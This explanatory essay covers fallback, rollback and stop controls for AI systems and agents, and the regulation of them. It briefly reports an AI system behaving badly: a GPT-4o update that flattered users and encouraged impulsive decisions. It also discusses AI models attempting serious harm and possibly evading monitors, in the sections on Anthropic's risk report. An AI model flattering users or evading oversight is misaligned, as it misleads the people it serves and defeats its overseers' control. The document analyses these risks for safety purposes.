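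The hourly limit reduces the losses from a fault that nobody has noticed. An agent that paid £100 on every request would spend £20,000 an hour, or £1.2 million over a 60-hour weekend. With the limit, it stops after 80 refunds. The payment system has to enforce the limit, because an agent that misjudges refunds may also disregard its instructions. A fault that overpays by a few pounds each time would stay below the limit, so staff also check a sample.

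The agent may also stop after paying a customer but before recording the payment, and the next attempt would pay the customer again. To prevent this, the shop can give each refund a unique number and have the payment system reject any number it has already paid. The shop can also hold every payment for an hour to give staff time to cancel mistakes. Customers expect to wait a few days for a refund, so the extra hour matters little to them.

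The shop should step down automatically, but a person should decide when it steps back up. Otherwise it could alternate between steps, as Cloudflare's network alternated between working and failing.

### Releasing in stages and rolling back

The first stage of a release has to be large enough for any fault to appear, and someone has to be looking for it. If a fault occurs in one conversation in 10,000, a stage of 5,000 conversations has a 39 per cent chance of including it, and a stage of 30,000 has a 95 per cent chance.

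In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had first tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy and decided to release the update.

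OpenAI thinks one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial meant to check this training also relied on users' reactions, so it shared a weakness with it. A larger trial of the same kind would probably have given the same result.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation), which quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. The prompt change served as a partial fallback until the full rollback was complete.

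Restoring the old model did not undo the effects of any advice users had already followed. Rolling back an agent can be even harder, because the old version may be unable to read files or memories the new one has written. Developers should test for this before release, while they can still change the new format.

OpenAI now says it will block a release over problems like sycophancy even when user trials look good. It also planned an early test for users who want to give direct feedback. A company can stage a release by how much it trusts different users. In June 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of security partners, while the public received Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards.

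### The case against fallback

Most of these designs add a mode that the system seldom uses. In *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* (2019), Amazon engineer Jacob Gabrielson argues that such designs often make outages worse. The article, published by Amazon Web Services, grew out of his 2006 internal paper. He defines fallback narrowly, as getting the same result by a different mechanism.

His main example is an outage in about 2001. Amazon's website had started showing a shipping time for every product. The database that held this information couldn't handle so many requests, so each web server kept a cache, a local store of recent answers. If its cache failed, the server would query the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time. Every server then queried the database, which locked up. The whole website went down, and warehouses around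 the world stopped because they needed the same database. Without the fallback, the website would only have stopped showing shipping times.

Gabrielson draws several objections to fallback from cases like this. Engineers can seldom reproduce a real overload in a test. A fault in the fallback can stay hidden for years, until the people who wrote the code have forgotten how it works. The fallback may also add load when the system has the least spare capacity. Finally, Gabrielson questions why engineers would keep a second mechanism only for emergencies, since they could use it all the time if it is more reliable and shouldn't depend on it in an emergency if it is worse.

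The last objection is the weakest, because a worse mechanism can be the right choice for a short time if it can carry the load. A spare tyre, for example, is worse than a normal one but will get a car to a garage. Amazon's fallback could not carry the load, and its engineers had reason to know this, because they had added the caches to protect the database. Gabrielson's evidence also comes from one company, and people remember a fallback that caused a disaster better than one that worked. He accepts that some fallbacks are necessary, such as airport staff writing flight times on whiteboards when the screens fail.

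His argument applies best to fallbacks that take over the full workload, such as a second model provider, and much less to those that reduce the work. Switching off the refund agent, for example, adds almost no load except on the staff who answer the forms later.

Gabrielson's main answer is to run both mechanisms all the time, so that engineers find faults during normal operation. An application could send 5 per cent of its requests to its second provider every day, which would show whether its instructions still work there. This would not show whether that provider could accept twenty times as many requests at once, so the customer has to arrange the extra capacity separately. The shop could run its fixed rules on every request in the background and compare the results with the agent's decisions, at almost no cost.

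Drills are the next best thing where constant use is impractical. Suppose something breaks the fallback λ times a year on average, and each drill finds the fault and leads to an immediate repair. If drills are T years apart, the chance that the fallback is broken when the system needs it is

1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / λT

| Time between drills | Chance that the fallback is broken, if λ is 1 |
|---|---|
| One year | 37% |
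| One month | 4% |
| One week | 1% |

A drill can expose only the faults that its conditions trigger. Amazon's engineers could have switched off the cache on one server every week without overloading the database. To expose the overload risk, they would have had to switch off the caches on many servers at once, under heavy traffic, and stop as soon as the database slowed.

Gabrielson also recommends simpler options that leave less to go wrong. A company can sometimes do more good by spending the money for a fallback on making the main system more reliable. It can also deliver data before anyone needs it. AWS sends its servers their identity credentials in advance, and these stay valid for many hours, so the servers keep working if the delivery system breaks down. The shop could likewise copy its order records to the fixed-rules program every night. If the main database failed, the program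 could still settle refunds on orders from before that day, provided it also kept its own list of refunds already paid.

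## How common missing fallback is, and what the rules require

Companies know how to build fallbacks for AI, and some designs cost very little. The evidence mostly shows that developers publish too little for outsiders to check how many companies have one. Critics often claim that organisations deploy AI without a fallback, which is plausible but hard to verify.

### What the AI Agent Index records

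The most careful count is *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, in which Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 general-purpose agents that were available to the public at the end of 2025. They started with 95 candidates and kept those that could work with little supervision and that either had many users or came from a major developer. They filled in 45 fields for each agent using documentation, websites, published papers and demonstrations, but did not test how the agents behaved. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but fewer than a quarter replied, and only four sent substantive comments.

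Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four others (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n) had no documented way, although they run autonomously. Some business platforms only let a company stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment, so it can't stop one misbehaving agent without losing the others.

Eight of the fields concerned safety and evaluation, for a total of 240 entries across the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of those entries, or 56 per cent.

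| Type of agent | Number in the Index | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Business workflow | 13 | 66% |
| Browser | 5 | 60% |
| Chat with tools | 12 | 44% |

Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields. The agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had it in one.

Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they found no public information about a safeguard, so the safeguard may still exist. They wrote "None" only when they could confirm that it did not. If the 20 documented stop controls are real, between zero and a third of the agents lack one, and public documents cannot narrow that range.

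Documentation can also overstate a system's fallback. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, an early version of Opus 4.6 had a command for ending its task, but the command didn't work because of a configuration error. Even a working stop control is only part of a fallback, because someone or something else has to do the agent's work once it stops.

### The missing survey

A survey of the organisations that use AI would be better evidence. Good figures exist for adoption, such as a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, cited by Staufer and colleagues, in which 62 per cent were at least experimenting with agents. But there appears to be no independent survey of similar size from 2025 or 2026 that asked companies what they would do if their AI failed. Firms that sell backup and recovery services publish figures on this, but their surveys are a poor substitute because alarming results help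 them sell those services.

Such a survey would have to cover whether fallbacks are tested as well as whether they exist. Suppose 70 companies out of 100 have a written fallback. Thirty of them test and repair it every month, and the other 40 wrote it three years ago and have never tried it. If each fallback breaks once a year on average, about 96 per cent of the tested ones will work when needed, but only about 5 per cent (e⁻³) of the untested ones will. About 31 companies would then have a working fallback, fewer than half of the 70 that would say yes if asked only whether they had one.

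News reports can't be used to estimate how often fallback is missing, either. The stalled robotaxis in San Francisco and the deleted PocketOS database became known because the first response failed. When a company's model goes down and its staff take over, it rarely makes the news.

### Limited capability as a safeguard

The developers of the most advanced models publish more safety information than most, and outsiders have begun to review it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. In their October review, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR agreed that this was the best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were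 not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

Anthropic's wording is also cautious in places. It considers catastrophic harm from misalignment it knows about "likely to be mitigated". If the misalignment is severe, present in all of a model's behaviour and undetected, it considers mitigation only "somewhat likely", though it thinks such misalignment is very unlikely.

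The reason for the low risk matters because capability is changing. Roughly,

P(catastrophe) = P(model attempts serious harm) × P(it is capable of it) × P(safeguards fail to stop it)

where each probability assumes that the earlier events have happened. Suppose the three values are 1 in 100, 1 in 100 and 1 in 2. The product is 1 in 20,000, and nearly all of the protection comes from the first two factors. If a later model has an even chance of being capable enough, the risk rises to 1 in 400, although the safeguards are as good as before. To bring it back to 1 in 20,000, they would have to fail only once in 100 attempts instead of once in two. They might actually get worse, since a more capable model may also be better at evading a monitor.

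These numbers are invented to illustrate a real problem. Anthropic could at least have checked at any time whether its cybersecurity tests were isolated. Limited capability is a less dependable safeguard than isolation, because the company's main business is making its models more capable.

A developer may also notice the change late. METR had much fuller access, including a private version of the report, for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure. Anthropic lists a sudden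 change in capabilities with scale as one of the limitations of its assessment. Developers therefore need to prepare strong safeguards before capability rises, along with a plan for restricting or withdrawing the model if those safeguards are not ready.

### Why withdrawing a model is hard

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, gave an early account of why a model gets harder to withdraw over time. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days. Few customers depended on either. Once customers have built a model into their own products, withdrawing it breaks those products and drives some customers to competitors. In some industries, it could lead to deaths. A cautious developer also loses business to less cautious rivals when it withdraws a model, so it may be too reluctant to do so.

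They therefore recommend steps between full service and none. A developer can block certain users, limit the number of requests, remove features such as web access, or forbid high-stakes uses. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a company cuts everyone's hourly limit after discovering misuse, but exempts pre-approved emergency services and energy companies. If a developer has to withdraw the model completely, it should move safety-critical customers first, to a less capable model or to human operators. Its contracts should allow this and exclude such emergencies from any availability guarantee, so that the developer is not under pressure to restore a dangerous model.

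Falling back to an older model has limits. If the older model accepts only shorter inputs, it will reject longer requests that its successor could handle. It may also share the dangerous behaviour, so in another of the scenarios the company keeps earlier models offline until it has checked them for the same fault. None of these measures works for models whose weights are public, because the developer no longer controls who runs them.

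Later events fit the argument about dependence. Few businesses depended on Fable 5 when Anthropic suspended it days after its launch. But when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 to make way for GPT-5, users who had grown attached to the old model protested, and the company brought it back for paying subscribers within days. Safety was not the reason for the removal, and OpenAI might have refused to bring the model back if it had been. Still, the episode shows how quickly customers can put pressure on a developer.

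### Why organisations go without

A fallback costs money every day and may not be needed for years. Let C be the yearly cost of keeping it ready, f the number of failures a year, and L the harm it would prevent each time. The fallback is worth having when

C < fL

But the organisation that pays for it may bear only a share s of the harm, so its own accounts favour the fallback only when

C < sfL

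Suppose a fallback costs £100,000 a year and would prevent £1 million of harm once every five years, or £200,000 a year on average. If the company bears only 30 per cent of the harm, the fallback saves it just £60,000 a year, so it has a financial reason to do without. Other people, such as patients waiting for an ambulance held up by a stalled robotaxi, bear the rest of the harm. In this example, a fine or liability rule that made the company bear more than half of the harm would change the decision.

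The cost of a fallback also depends on when the organisation decides to have one. When an AI system first arrives, the old process still works, with trained staff and usable records, so keeping part of it going is fairly cheap. A year or two later, the staff may have left or lost practice, and the organisation may have cancelled the old software. It then has to rebuild the process, often during the failure, as PocketOS's customers did.

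Customers also struggle to estimate f because they cannot see what their suppliers depend on. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, chooses its model automatically and supports only OpenAI's. A business that used Breeze for its daily work and ChatGPT as the backup would depend on OpenAI's models for both. In a 2024 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46 per cent said they only partly understood the AI they used. The regulators linked this mainly to models bought from other companies.

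All of these explanations are reasonable, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. Their relative importance would affect the choice of remedy. Liability addresses harm to others, while a duty to disclose dependencies would help customers who want a fallback but cannot tell which fallbacks are independent.

### What the rules require

Several recent rules address fallback, with very different force.

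| Rule | Status of fallback | Who checks | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A means of stopping safely is required | Usually the provider itself, with public authorities able to investigate | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Resilience is required; a backup is one permitted way to achieve it | As for Article 14 | As for Article 14 |
| EU financial resilience law | Tested continuity and exit plans are required | Financial supervisors | Has applied since 17 January 2025 |
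| CISA and partners' guidance | Suggested | Nobody | Published 3 December 2025 |
| California robotaxi rules | A safe stop and staffed support are required | The state's Department of Motor Vehicles | Approved 28 April 2026 |
| Texas robotaxi law | The ability to reach a minimal risk condition is required | The company declares it, and the state can act on serious danger | Authorisation required since 28 May 2026 |

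### The EU AI Act

Articles 14 and 15 apply to *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes many uses of AI in hiring, education, biometrics and access to essential services, as well as AI in certain regulated products. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, the people overseeing a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

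Article 15 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It lets providers achieve this through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". A provider can therefore comply without a backup if it makes the system resilient in another way.

Neither article requires anyone to keep the work going after the system stops. Article 26 requires an organisation using a high-risk system to suspend it if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. An employer that no longer has its old way of sorting job applications would then have to stop hiring or improvise.

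Most providers of stand-alone systems will assess their own compliance. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, and AI in regulated products goes through the product's usual approval procedure. National authorities can investigate afterwards and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

These duties were originally due to apply to stand-alone systems on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. Systems already on the market by those dates are generally exempt unless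 their design changes significantly.

One reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was that lawmakers wanted companies to have the necessary standards and guidelines before the requirements applied. A provider told to make its system "as resilient as possible" needs to know how regulators will judge that. But no company has to comply with either article for at least another year.

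### Financial firms and industrial plants

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) goes further, but it applies only to banks, insurers and other financial firms. It covers digital services from outside suppliers, which would normally include a hosted language model. If such a service supports a critical or important function, Article 28 requires the firm to document an exit plan and test it sufficiently. The firm must identify alternatives and be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business or harming its service to clients.

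An exit plan is for ending a contract in an orderly way, perhaps over months. DORA separately requires continuity plans for sudden failures, which most firms must test at least once a year. Together these duties cover an outage like the one on 3 September 2026 and the permanent loss of a model. They do not require a second model running in parallel, so a bank could plan to return the work to its staff if a test showed this was feasible.

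National financial supervisors check compliance. Firms must also keep a register of their technology contracts, which lets supervisors see when many firms depend on the same supplier. The EU's supervisory authorities directly oversee the suppliers they consider critical. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company whose main business is developing AI models.

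Advice for industrial plants is voluntary. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, representing seven countries in total, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in 2025. Operational technology means the computers that control physical processes, such as those in power stations and water works. The agencies warn that a model can drift away from the process it is meant to represent, and that AI can lead people to bypass safety procedures. They advise operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions, ensure that AI can fail without disrupting critical operations, and include AI in their incident response plans. The advice is sound, but no agency checks whether a plant follows it. A plant's existing safety regulations still apply, whether or not they mention AI.

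### Robotaxis in California and Texas

California law has long required an automated vehicle to be able to stop completely if its technology fails and nobody takes over. In April 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) added rules for the people and procedures that support the vehicles. To get a permit, a company must now present a structured case that its hardware, software and operations are safe (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). In each phase of testing, it must also complete 50,000 miles for ordinary vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

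Some of the rules address problems that the San Francisco blackout exposed, such as long waits on Waymo's hotline. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* reports that companies must now respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists requirements to train remote assistants and to report system failures and immobilised vehicles. Consistent reports could prevent another dispute over how many cars stalled. The DMV can also limit a fleet's size, area or speed, or the weather in which it operates, without suspending the whole service.

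Officials can now electronically order robotaxis out of an emergency area. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that fleets must leave within two minutes. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the duty as directing the fleet to leave or avoid the area, which is easier to meet because a company could send the direction promptly while its cars remained stuck in traffic. The order also could not reach cars that had lost their connection.

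Since 1 July, police have been able to issue a notice when they see an automated vehicle apparently break a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). On 4 July, Waymo's cars clogged San Francisco again during the fireworks. This was too early to judge the rules as a whole, but it shows that bringing them into force was not enough to prevent the congestion.

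Texas relies much more on the company's word. Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* requires a commercial driverless vehicle to be capable of reaching a minimal risk condition if its driving system fails. The applicant acknowledges in writing that its vehicles can do this and certifies that it has given the state a plan for emergency crews. If the application is complete, the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) must approve it. The statute does not require a demonstration, and the authorisation has no expiry date. San Saba News' *Texas begins enforcement of commercial automated vehicle requirements* reports that companies have needed this authorisation since 28 May 2026.

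TxDMV can suspend a company immediately if it fails to update its documents. If a vehicle is dangerous, the department must first give the company notice and a reasonable time to correct the problem. According to a TxDMV handout for police, the department can act only when a vehicle's operation could cause serious bodily injury. A jam like the one in San Francisco would probably not qualify unless, for example, it delayed an ambulance carrying someone in danger. The statute also bars Texas cities from regulating automated vehicles.

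The Texas definition of a minimal risk condition also does not specify where a car may stop. It describes "a stable and stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a collision when a trip cannot continue. A car stopped in a traffic lane could meet it, as it could under the UN's draft vehicle rules. Both states' systems are too new to show which leads to fewer stranded cars.

### Objections on cost and rigidity

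Mandatory fallback is a heavier burden for small firms than for large ones. A large bank can spread the cost of testing an exit plan over millions of customers, but a small insurer may need almost as many hours of work for the same model. If the requirement makes AI too expensive for small firms, it could also leave the market to a few large ones and increase everyone's dependence on them. DORA reduces this problem by scaling many duties to a firm's size and risk. The EU gave a similar reason for amending the AI Act. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the amendment as an attempt to simplify the law and reduce the regulatory burden.

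A rule's rigidity can be more dangerous than its cost, because the rule may require the wrong fallback. In the Cruise case, for example, a duty to pull over after every crash would have been the wrong requirement. Gabrielson's objection to seldom-used fallbacks also applies especially to a backup that exists only to satisfy a rule.

A regulator could set the result and leave the method to the company. It could require a bank to restore payments within a set time, or a robotaxi company to clear its cars from the road after losing its network, and then ask the company to prove in a drill that it can. This would address most of Gabrielson's objection, because the company would find many of its backup's faults during the drill. A drill would also reveal more than California's mileage requirement, because cars can drive 50,000 miles without all failing at the same time.

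But rules about results are harder to enforce. A company may choose an easy drill, so the regulator needs people who can judge whether it was realistic. Checking a written statement, as Texas does, takes far less work. A state with few inspectors might do best to require a few demanding drills from the largest fleets, which can block many more streets, and accept written statements from the rest.

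Many uses of AI need no rule. DORA's strictest duties apply to critical or important functions and the AI Act's to high-risk systems, so a firm that uses a chatbot to draft its newsletter can do without an exit plan. If the chatbot fails, an employee can write the newsletter, or the firm can send it a day late.
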